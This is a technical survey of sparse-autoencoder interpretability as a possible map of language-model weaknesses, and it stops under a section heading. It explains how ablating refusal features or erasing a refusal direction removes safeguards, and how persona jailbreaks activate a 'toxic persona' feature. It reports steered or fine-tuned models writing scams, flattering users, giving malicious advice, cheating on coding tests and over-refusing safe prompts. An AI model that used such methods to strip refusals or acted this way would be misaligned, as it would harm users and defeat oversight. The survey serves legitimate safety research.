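# Sparse autoencoder features as a guide to a language model's exploitable behaviors

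## What is a feature dictionary, and what would make it a map of weaknesses?

A feature dictionary is a list of directions in a language model's internal activity, usually with a short description of each. Researchers build it by training a small second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on records of that activity. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and since 2023 researchers have extended it from very small models to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Some entries have descriptions such as "harmful request", "refusal" or "deception", which raises the question of whether someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behavior, could use the dictionary to identify the model's weaknesses and then find text that triggers them.

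### Neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. A layer normally contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms each token's numbers separately. Both blocks add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The individual units inside the MLP are called neurons.

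Researchers need feature dictionaries because many neurons in a language model stand for more than one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a one-layer language model, describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. An observer who knows that such a neuron is active learns very little about what the model is processing.

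The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space can hold only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colors represented in two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. An activation of pure red gives a reading of 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the other colors, and setting negative readings to zero removes this interference completely. When red and green occur together, the red and green readings both drop to 0.5 because each color partly cancels the other. The scheme works well as long as few features are present at once, which is why sparsity matters so much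 in this literature.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks and warned that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is also only one way that neurons can become polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is active for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways, including features that are perpendicular to one another but do not line up with the neurons. In all these cases, the remedy is to look for directions other than the neurons.

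### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE looks for those directions by rebuilding each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a study from OpenAI, give the standard form. With x for the activation, and with the symbols slightly simplified:

Encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

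Each feature in the dictionary has one row in the matrix E and one column in the matrix D, and that column is the feature's direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. The list z holds the strength of every feature on this input. The first part of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt activation x̂. The second part, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ, which raises the loss when many features are active.

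Gao and colleagues prefer another sparsity rule. Their encoder, z = TopK(E(x − b)), keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss is just the squared error.

In a toy example of both rules, the activation is x = (3, 4, 1) and the dictionary has four entries. The labels are invented, the offsets are zero, and each encoder row equals its entry's direction, so an entry's score is the dot product of its direction with x.

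| Entry | Direction | Label | Score on x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | dates | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | weather | 4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | French | 1 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | cooking | 5 |

With k = 1 the encoder keeps only cooking, at strength 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and the squared error is 1. This recovers the first two numbers exactly but loses the third, so the French entry is zero even though the passage may well have been in French. The example also contains a polysemantic neuron, because the first number in the activation is 3 both for a text about dates at strength 3 and for a text about cooking at strength 5.

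Under the L1 rule, let λ be 0.1. Dates at 3, weather at 4 and French at 1 rebuild x perfectly, for a penalty of 0.8. Cooking at 5 and French at 1 also rebuild it perfectly, for a penalty of 0.6, so training favors the second combination. Lowering both of its strengths slightly reduces the total further. At 4.95 and 0.95, the error rises to 0.005 but the penalty falls to 0.59, for a total of 0.595. Gao and colleagues cite this shrinkage as a fault of the L1 penalty and one reason for using top-k.

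Real dictionaries are far larger. Bricken and colleagues split a block of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, using 8 billion recorded activations. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-entry dictionary on GPT-4 activations from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through models of that family. About 7% of its entries were dead, meaning that they had stopped activating on any text. Such a dictionary describes only the part of the model its activations came from, and it captures computation elsewhere only to the extent that it affects those activations.

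Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features, and neither version of the loss contains a term for meaning, harm or the model's behavior. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the recovery of any particular structure as a separate result that researchers have to establish.

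### Transcoders

A transcoder has almost the same equations as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its input activation, it takes the input to an MLP block and approximates the block's output. The error term becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) blindly evaluated 50 random features from each and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable, a very small difference.

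Transcoders make a model's computation easier to trace. The direct link between an earlier transcoder feature and a later one has a fixed part, which is the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's encoder row. A researcher can calculate this from the weights without running the model on any text. The link's effect on a given input also depends on how strongly the earlier feature is active.

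Research on transcoders has also produced evidence that neurons are easier to interpret than is usually assumed. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders and found many features that simply copy one neuron. In late layers of the Gemma family, these copies accounted for 57.9% of feature activity in the smallest model and 82.8% in the largest. A neuron still responds to a mixture of things across its whole range, but its strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, likewise found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. Anyone with the weights already has the neurons, so a dictionary has to improve on them enough to justify training it.

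### Where the labels come from

Training gives each entry a direction and a number, but no name. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the main ways Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) work out what a feature represents is to collect dataset texts that activate it to varying degrees and look for what the texts share. With millions of features, people can't do this by hand, so a second language model does most of the reading.

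Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for labelling features. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 activating snippets of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and it wrote a short description. A scoring model then had to use the description to sort new snippets into those that activated the feature and those that didn't. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

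The choice of snippets shapes the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the strongest examples, the labels were specific but missed much of what activated the feature at lower strengths. Examples from the full range gave broader labels that were sometimes too vague to be useful. Rarely active features are also hard to label. In one dictionary of 131,000 features for the model Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active in the 10-million-token sample and about 30% were active no more than 200 times, although using longer passages reduced the share that were never active to 5%. A weakness with an unusual trigger could easily correspond to one of these features, and a labelling model can't describe a feature without examples of it.

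Most labels also describe only the text that activates a feature, not the feature's effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs. To catch such cases, they added an intervention-based score, which measures whether changing a feature makes its description easier to guess from the text the model writes. This distinction matters when looking for weaknesses, because a feature labeled "deception" might be active whenever a novel has a liar in it, which wouldn't show that increasing its activation makes the model lie.

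A label is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, as Lamsiyah and colleagues do. More recent pipelines put this into practice. For example, *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that proposes a label, tests it on new text and revises it.

### Steering, ablation and refusal

Steering means changing the model's behavior by adding or scaling a feature's direction while the model runs. Ablation means setting the feature's strength to zero to see what depends on it. Both fit one formula, which Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend because it leaves the SAE's own errors out of the result:

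x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z holds the original strengths and z′ the edited ones. In the toy case, doubling cooking from 5 to 10 turns (3, 4, 1) into (6, 8, 1), and ablating it gives (0, 0, 1). A cruder method replaces the whole activation with the SAE's rebuilt version. That would also remove the 1 in third place, so any change in the model's output might come from losing French rather than from editing cooking. The procedure is nearly the same for a transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds D(z′ − z) to the output of the MLP block.

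Refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests, is the behavior that matters most here. A jailbreak is an input or an internal change that makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The best-known internal jailbreak uses no dictionary. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) computed a difference-in-means direction by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing such a direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones, including a question about the benefits of yoga. A single direction now looks too simple, because *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found several geometrically distinct refusal directions, though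 they share a large component whose removal still suppressed refusal broadly.

Erasing a direction is easy to confuse with ablating a feature, but the two can have different effects. For the toy activation (3, 0, 0) with k = 1, dates scores 3 and cooking scores 1.8, so the encoder keeps dates and sets cooking to zero. Ablating the cooking feature then changes nothing, but erasing the cooking direction subtracts 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and leaves (1.92, −1.44, 0). Erasing is blunter because it changes any activation that overlaps with the direction, whether or not the feature is active.

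A probe is a simple classifier for one chosen property. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear version, in which training finds a direction whose dot product with an activation, squashed to a value between 0 and 1, separates examples with the property from examples without it. Probes and difference-in-means directions both require a person to name the property in advance and supply examples. An SAE requires neither, which is the main reason to think a dictionary could reveal a weakness nobody had thought to look for.

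### The private copy and the deployed model

A weight holder is anyone who can run and inspect a private copy of the model. For models with published weights, this means anyone with enough hardware. For closed models, it could mean the developer's staff, an outside auditor with the right access, or a thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a thief who has broken into the server that runs the model and must send the weights out over the network without being detected. This thief gets the actual weights, unlike an outsider who trains an imitation on the model's answers.

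Someone with a copy of the model can record any activation, attach a dictionary, and steer or ablate its features. But turning down a refusal feature in that copy doesn't affect the deployed model, which runs on other hardware and which outsiders can reach only through inputs.

How much this limits the holder depends on their aim. A holder who only wants forbidden text can get it from the edited copy. But to mislead a company's assistant, or misuse the tools and data it can reach, they have to act on the deployed model, using the private copy to prepare inputs.

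*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a work on model stealing, notes that most methods for crafting adversarial inputs need full access to a model's internals, and that inputs made on a substitute model can also work on the real target. In experiments on image classifiers, *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) found that attackers with an exact replica of the target succeeded more often than attackers who relied on transfer from a different model. The same may well be true of language models, but the advantage in those experiments came from the weights alone, without a feature dictionary.

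Success on the private copy can also overstate what would happen in deployment, because the weight holder chooses the conditions on the copy, while the developer chooses the instructions and filters around the deployed model. Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from models' weights and measured how often the models complied with a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B complied 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (the standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) and 79.9% without it. The prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B, which complied 79.2% of the time with it and 74.8% without it.

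### Four tests

According to Bricken and colleagues, a good dictionary lets people interpret when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and its features together account for much of what the layer does. One use they listed for such a dictionary is designing inputs that activate a given feature and elicit certain outputs. A map of weaknesses depends on that use, so it has to meet a stricter standard, which can be stated as four questions.

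1. Does the dictionary cover the behavior? Some feature, or a small group of them, must be active when the behavior occurs and mostly inactive when it doesn't. A reading of zero is weak evidence of absence, because a concept can be spread over several entries or absorbed into a more specialized one, and in tests with artificial data Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that good rebuilding can go along with poor recovery of the true features.

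2. Does the label describe it? A label that fits the snippets it came from has passed no test yet. It should predict activity on new text, near misses included. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the much broader label "stop" still earned a high score on an older measure.

3. Does changing the feature change the behavior? The comparison should include edits of the same size in other directions and a check that the model remains competent, since a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb the output. Even a clean effect can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a published counterexample in which an edit changed the model's answer through a pathway that had been dormant until the edit switched it on. The reverse error is possible too, because a model with a backup route may carry on as before when a feature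 it really uses is ablated.

4. Can an ordinary input move the feature and produce the behavior? The input has to be text that a user could send, and the model has to be unedited. Steering can set the cooking feature in the toy example to 500, which gives the activation (300, 400, 1), and perhaps no sentence in any language does the same. An input may also move the feature by the right amount and leave the behavior as it was, if the model needs other conditions as well. A weight holder who is content with the private copy can stop at the third question, but an attack on the deployed model needs a yes to this one.

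## What happens when features for harm, refusal or instruction-following are changed?

Changing a refusal feature changes how often a language model refuses. Researchers have shown this since 2024 in models from the Phi, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. It is less clear what else changes, and whether a model depends on the feature or only responds when it is artificially activated.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstrations

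The best-known early evidence comes from Anthropic, where Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs in 2024 on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in commercial use. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Some of the features were active on security holes in code, hidden backdoors, slurs, flattery, secrecy, scam emails or biological weapons. The team found them mainly by giving the model a few texts on a topic and seeing which features became active.

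Steering these features produced matching behavior. When the team raised the unsafe-code feature well above the highest strength they had observed, the model wrote a program with a memory error that it otherwise avoided. With a flattery feature raised, it extravagantly praised a user who claimed to have invented a well-known proverb. Raising the scam-email feature jailbroke the model through a change to its internal activations, and it wrote a fraudulent appeal for money that it normally refused to write. Each demonstration compares sample outputs before and after steering, so it shows that the effect can happen but not how often.

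When Templeton and colleagues pushed a feature for hatred and slurs very high, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They point out that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal operation, since the edit forces it toward behavior it was strongly trained to avoid.

To study refusal, the team used attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's choice of one next word over another. When the model was about to decline a question about making an illegal drug, the feature with the largest attribution toward the word "cannot" was a general harm feature, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. Attribution is useful because how strongly a feature activates is a poor guide to its effect. For one trivia question, which the team admits is somewhat cherry-picked, only three of the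 ten most active features were among the ten whose ablation changed the answer most.

Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of safety-related features. Training on varied text exposes any model to many stories of betrayal and killer robots, and there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". They added that their work did not show any of the features to be useful for safety in practice. The dictionary of any capable model will probably contain features with alarming labels, so the labels alone can't show whether a model is dangerous.

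### Turning refusal up

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of changing a refusal feature over whole test sets. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model with extensive safety training, and an SAE with 24,576 features. To choose a feature, they recorded which ones were active while the model refused one typical harmful request, which gave fewer than 100 candidates. They then amplified candidates on a sample of 250 test questions, found several that made the model refuse more often, and used the most consistent one for their main experiments.

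They steered the model by clamping a feature, which means holding it at a fixed strength whatever the input. The table compares two clamping strengths with the unsteered model and with a system prompt instructing the model to consider safety before answering.

| Measure | No steering | Moderate clamp | Strong clamp | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
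| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% | 29.4% |
| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them worded to mislead the model. Crescendo is an attack that works toward a harmful request over several turns. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school math problems.

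Steering made the model safer but greatly reduced its benchmark accuracy. Its 36% on MMLU is not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals don't explain the loss. The steered model got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it picked option C far more often than any other. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy could do even more damage, which suggests that the loss comes from forcing one feature on everywhere and has little to do with safety. The results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0% and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The plain system prompt did slightly better than the strong clamp against multi-turn attacks and barely lowered benchmark scores, but it stopped far fewer of the single-turn prompts.

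In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on two small Qwen3 models. They also picked the feature from a single example of refusal, and they steered by adding its direction to the residual stream. Besides WildGuard, they used XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and a mixed set of harmful and ordinary requests.

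| Model | Test set | Unsafe prompts refused, before and after steering | Safe prompts refused, before and after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
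| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

Steering raised the larger model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts to 93% or more on two of the test sets but only to 54.9% on WildGuard. On every set, refusals of safe prompts rose by more percentage points than refusals of unsafe ones. On XSTest and the mixed set, this is partly because unsafe refusals had little room left to rise. That doesn't explain the WildGuard result, since the steered model still failed to refuse 45% of the unsafe prompts there. The feature seems to increase refusals in general more than it helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

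As a comparison, He, Wang and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B with a random feature, which cut its refusals of unsafe XSTest prompts from 68.5% to 2.3%, and on the mixed set from 76.0% to 1.2%. The chosen feature raised refusals instead, which supports the claim that it is special. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so a model that produced gibberish would have scored as fully compliant. In experiments that try to lower refusal, a drop measured this way could mean that the edit unlocked harmful help, or only that it broke the model.

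Experiments with directions found without SAEs also suggest that steering increases refusal in general. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compared difference-in-means directions for 11 categories of refusal and related non-compliance, from hate speech to unanswerable questions. Steering along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, with nearly the same trade-off, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. This similarity may be explained by an SAE analysis in which the categories shared a core of common features and differed in a long tail of specialized ones. The size of the effect varies by model, however. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding refusal directions had a strong effect in Llama models, a moderate one in Qwen and a smaller one in Gemma.

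Developers can also build such directions into the weights. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, used the directions of safety-related features as the starting point for further training. Gemma 2 9B reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points above ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model, with only 0.19% as many trained parameters. This is good evidence that the directions are a useful place to start, but further training adjusts them, so the result only weakly supports the claim that any particular feature controls refusal.

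### Harm features and refusal features

Evidence from the harm feature in Claude 3 Sonnet suggested that a model first detects that a request is harmful and then refuses because of it. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they found a small set of features and showed that reducing these features made the model comply. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the sets for every category, while others appeared only in some.

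Turning down the shared features made the models comply much more often than turning down the category-specific ones, even for requests in the category those features were specific to. In Llama, turning down the specific features alone had little effect. Yeo and colleagues concluded that the shared features represent refusal and the specific ones represent kinds of harm.

They then tested whether the harm features drive the refusal features. Turning down the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, while turning down a random set of features 100 times larger reduced it by only 5% and 19%. The probability of the word that usually opens a refusal also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random set. This is fairly strong evidence of a causal chain from harm features to refusal features. It is limited,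 though, because the researchers considered only features close to the known refusal direction and would have missed any that worked differently. They also selected and tested refusal features on the same prompts when comparing ways to find them.

Yeo and colleagues also studied jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request as a harmless one. When these prompts worked, the refusal features were 73% less active in Gemma and 40% less active in Llama than for plainly worded versions of the same requests. When the prompts failed, the features were only 18% and 10% less active. Llama's harm features fell by just 10% even when the jailbreak succeeded, so the model seems to have still represented the request as harmful while its refusal features became less active. This difference was less clear in Gemma, where the harm features fell by 49%.

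### Dormant features that take over

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* that ablating a small set of refusal features often fails to stop a model from refusing, because other features become active when the first ones are gone.

Ablating features one at a time can miss those that control refusal, because a backup feature can compensate when the main one is removed. Suppose a model refuses whenever r = a + b reaches 1, where a is the strength of the main refusal feature and b = max(0, 1 − a) is the strength of a backup feature in a later layer. On a harmful request, a is 1, so b is 0 and r is 1. Ablating the main feature raises b to 1, so r stays at 1 and the model still refuses. Ablating only the backup changes nothing, since b is already 0. Only ablating both brings r down to 0. A researcher who tested each feature separately would conclude that neither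 mattered, and one who examined only active features would never test the backup.

Prakash and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful prompts. For each prompt, they searched for a set of features whose ablation made the model comply. They found one for about 70% of the prompts in Llama and 33% in Gemma. Across all prompts, the sets contained 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, so refusal appears much more diffuse in Gemma, the smaller model.

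Many of these features were inactive on the prompts for which they seemed to matter. When the researchers left the inactive features out of the ablation, successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. In Llama, 74% of the inactive features became active once the others were ablated. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features produced no jailbreaks in Llama and five in Gemma, so general damage to the model can't account for the result. Prakash and colleagues also used a classifier that checks for harmful content, to avoid counting gibberish as compliance.

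In Llama, about 97% of the dormant features that became active did so on the marker that opens every text, before the request begins. Yeo and colleagues had excluded that marker from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, in their view, uninformative. Some of the apparent backups could therefore be side effects of a disturbance at an unusual position. But turning up the dormant features in Gemma made the model call meditation harmful or refuse to discuss it, so at least some of them do affect refusal.

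Experiments without SAEs also find redundancy. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), about a third of a model's upstream components were enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the effect of refusal steering. In most models the other components contributed little, but in Qwen3-4B steering through them alone still gave an attack success rate of 34.6%. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026) found that a refusal steering vector kept most of its effect after up to about 40% of its entries were removed at random.

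Redundancy among features may explain why erasing the single direction found by Arditi and colleagues suppresses refusal so effectively when ablating individual features does not. Erasing a direction also removes the output of features that become active only after the edit, as long as that output lies along the direction. Prakash and colleagues built their feature sets starting from features aligned with the refusal direction, so many of the backup features probably write to it too.

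The labels were little help in finding these features. Most of the critical features had labels about programming or punctuation, and only some had labels about harm or violence. The researchers also assigned features to categories of harm based on which prompts activated them, then asked three people to categorize them using the labels and sample texts. The two methods agreed only 13.4% of the time.

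Prakash and colleagues also ablated features that were active on harmful prompts, which they chose by adapting the first step of O'Brien's selection method. This jailbroke Gemma on at most 10% of prompts and Llama on at most 7%. So a feature that increases refusal when forced on may not be needed for refusal in ordinary use.

### Can refusal and obedience change separately?

A model that refuses nothing is useful to an attacker only if it still follows instructions competently. For harmful requests, refusing less is by definition nearly the same as complying more. It is an open question whether an edit can change refusal without affecting ordinary instruction-following, or change instruction-following without affecting refusal.

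He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAIF*, 2025) searched for features that make a model follow an instruction. They compared 800 inputs with and without an instruction, such as translating a sentence into French, and worded the instruction in six ways across several languages. They ranked features by how often the instruction switched them on. They added the top features to the model's activations while it read text with no instruction, and a second model judged whether the first translated the text anyway.

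Changing any single feature failed to make the model follow the missing instruction. Even a feature that was strongly active on mentions of translation gave zero accuracy. Changing about 15 features together worked best. The model then fully followed the instruction around 25% of the time and at least partly followed it around 70% of the time. Performance got worse as the number of features rose toward 30. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), a later paper, also reports better steering from combining features with similar representations.

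These results don't show a single feature for obedience. The tasks were translation, summarizing and including a keyword, and each instruction had its own set of features. Steering also worked much better at the model's last layer than at earlier ones. French translation at least partly succeeded 64% of the time with steering at the last layer, but only 33% one layer earlier, and steering in the layers before that tended to produce repetitive text. The leading last-layer feature for French mainly raised the probability of words such as "French" and "Paris", so steering may change the answer's vocabulary more than any decision to follow the instruction.

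He, Zhao and colleagues did not test refusal, and none of the refusal studies changed instruction features, so the evidence on whether refusal and instruction-following can be changed separately is indirect. When Yeo and colleagues turned refusal features down, the models' reasoning scores dropped only slightly, except for Llama on one test. Accuracy fell sharply when O'Brien and colleagues turned refusal up. Lowering refusal therefore seems to affect other abilities less than raising it does, which is bad for defenders.

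Removing a model's safety refusals can leave some of its other refusals in place. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, ablating a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as those that were incomplete or beyond its abilities.

### Which causal claims hold

The best-supported claim is that turning up certain features raises refusal. It holds in several model families, and in the Qwen3 models, turning up a random feature lowered refusal instead. These features don't reliably separate harmful requests from harmless ones, since the steered models also refused many safe prompts.

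There is also good evidence that ablating or turning down sets of features can remove refusal from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Random controls had far smaller effects, and later defensive work such as *REINS* (2026) also uses random-feature controls. But the evidence is for sets of features, often fitted to a particular prompt. Finding no effect from changing one feature is weak evidence that it plays no role in refusal, since another feature may replace it. Successful steering also doesn't prove that refusal has a single control. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the number of directions needed to control it as unresolved. For instruction-following, the causal evidence covers a few simple tasks and doesn't extend to obedience in general.

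All of these causal claims rest on edits inside a copy of the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that misusing feature steering requires direct access to the weights, which would already let someone remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. Yeo and colleagues compared jailbreak prompts, which are ordinary inputs, but their evidence is observational. Refusal features were weaker on the prompts that succeeded, but the researchers had not designed those prompts to weaken them.

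## Do persona and deception features track what their names say?

Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a language model (trains it further on a small dataset) to give one narrow kind of bad answer, and the model then gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects too. For example, after fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

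Research on this effect has produced some of the best evidence that a single SAE feature can control a broad kind of misbehavior. But in a study of lying, most of the features labeled "deception" stayed inactive while a model told plain lies.

### How OpenAI selected its persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on a dataset of about 6,000 bad answers. Eight of the datasets contained wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and personal finance, and a ninth contained insecure code. They then tested each copy on 44 prompts that might bring out malicious behavior. A second model graded the answers and counted them as misaligned only if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

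To look for a cause inside the model, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base version, from before chat training. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 prompts and ranked the features by how much their average strength had increased. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and graded its answers again. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, adjusted the steering so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten that were strongest at causing misalignment under that limit. They worked out what the ten features represented after selecting them.

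All ten features made the original GPT-4o misaligned when turned up, and made the fine-tuned copies less misaligned when turned down. How much a feature's activity had increased was a poor guide to how strong its effect was. The feature with the strongest effect was not the one whose activity had risen most, and some of the ten were hundreds of places down the ranking by increase in activity.

Picking the best ten of 1,000 candidate features on a fixed set of prompts tends to exaggerate their effect on those prompts. The reduction in the fine-tuned copies is better evidence because the team selected the features by their effect on a different model.

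### The evidence for a "toxic persona"

Wang and colleagues called the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In web documents, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In real chat logs, it was most active on jailbreaks and on passages users themselves had described as offensive. When the team amplified it, GPT-4o answered in the style of a comically evil villain. The feature's direction was also similar to the directions that make the model produce words about killing and attacks.

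Wang and colleagues also tested whether the feature responds to jailbreaks in general or to one type. A persona jailbreak tells the assistant to become a character who ignores its rules, whereas other jailbreaks might present a harmful request as historical research or fiction. The team collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts posted online and 15,000 ordinary instructions, and had a model identify the persona jailbreaks. The feature's peak activity separated persona jailbreaks from ordinary instructions with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. AUROC here is the chance that the feature peaks higher on a randomly chosen persona jailbreak than on a randomly chosen prompt from the other group, so 0.5 would be no better than guessing.

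This result matters for attacks on deployed models because it shows that text a user could send activates a feature with a known effect on behavior. The team did not compare successful prompts with failed ones, so the result doesn't establish that the feature makes persona jailbreaks work.

Wang and colleagues found a plausible explanation for why training on bad car advice activates a villain persona. They steered GPT-4o with the persona feature and measured how well it predicted the text in each training set. Its predictions improved on all the sets of bad advice and got worse on almost all the sets of good advice. Strengthening the persona is therefore an easy way for training on bad advice to reduce prediction error, but it also strengthens the persona's other habits. Some reasoning models that the team had rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

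The name "toxic persona" fits the evidence better than a broader name such as "misalignment". Turning the feature up made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while turning up a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. Several of the ten features concerned sarcasm, and others concerned fiction, understatement and scathing reviews. Someone looking for dangerous features by their labels would probably have skipped most of them.

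The feature can also become more active without any visible misbehavior. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, its activity rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. The same happened in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, although that copy became more deceptive on other tests. High activity may be a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a model is currently behaving badly.

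### What attribution found that comparing activations had missed

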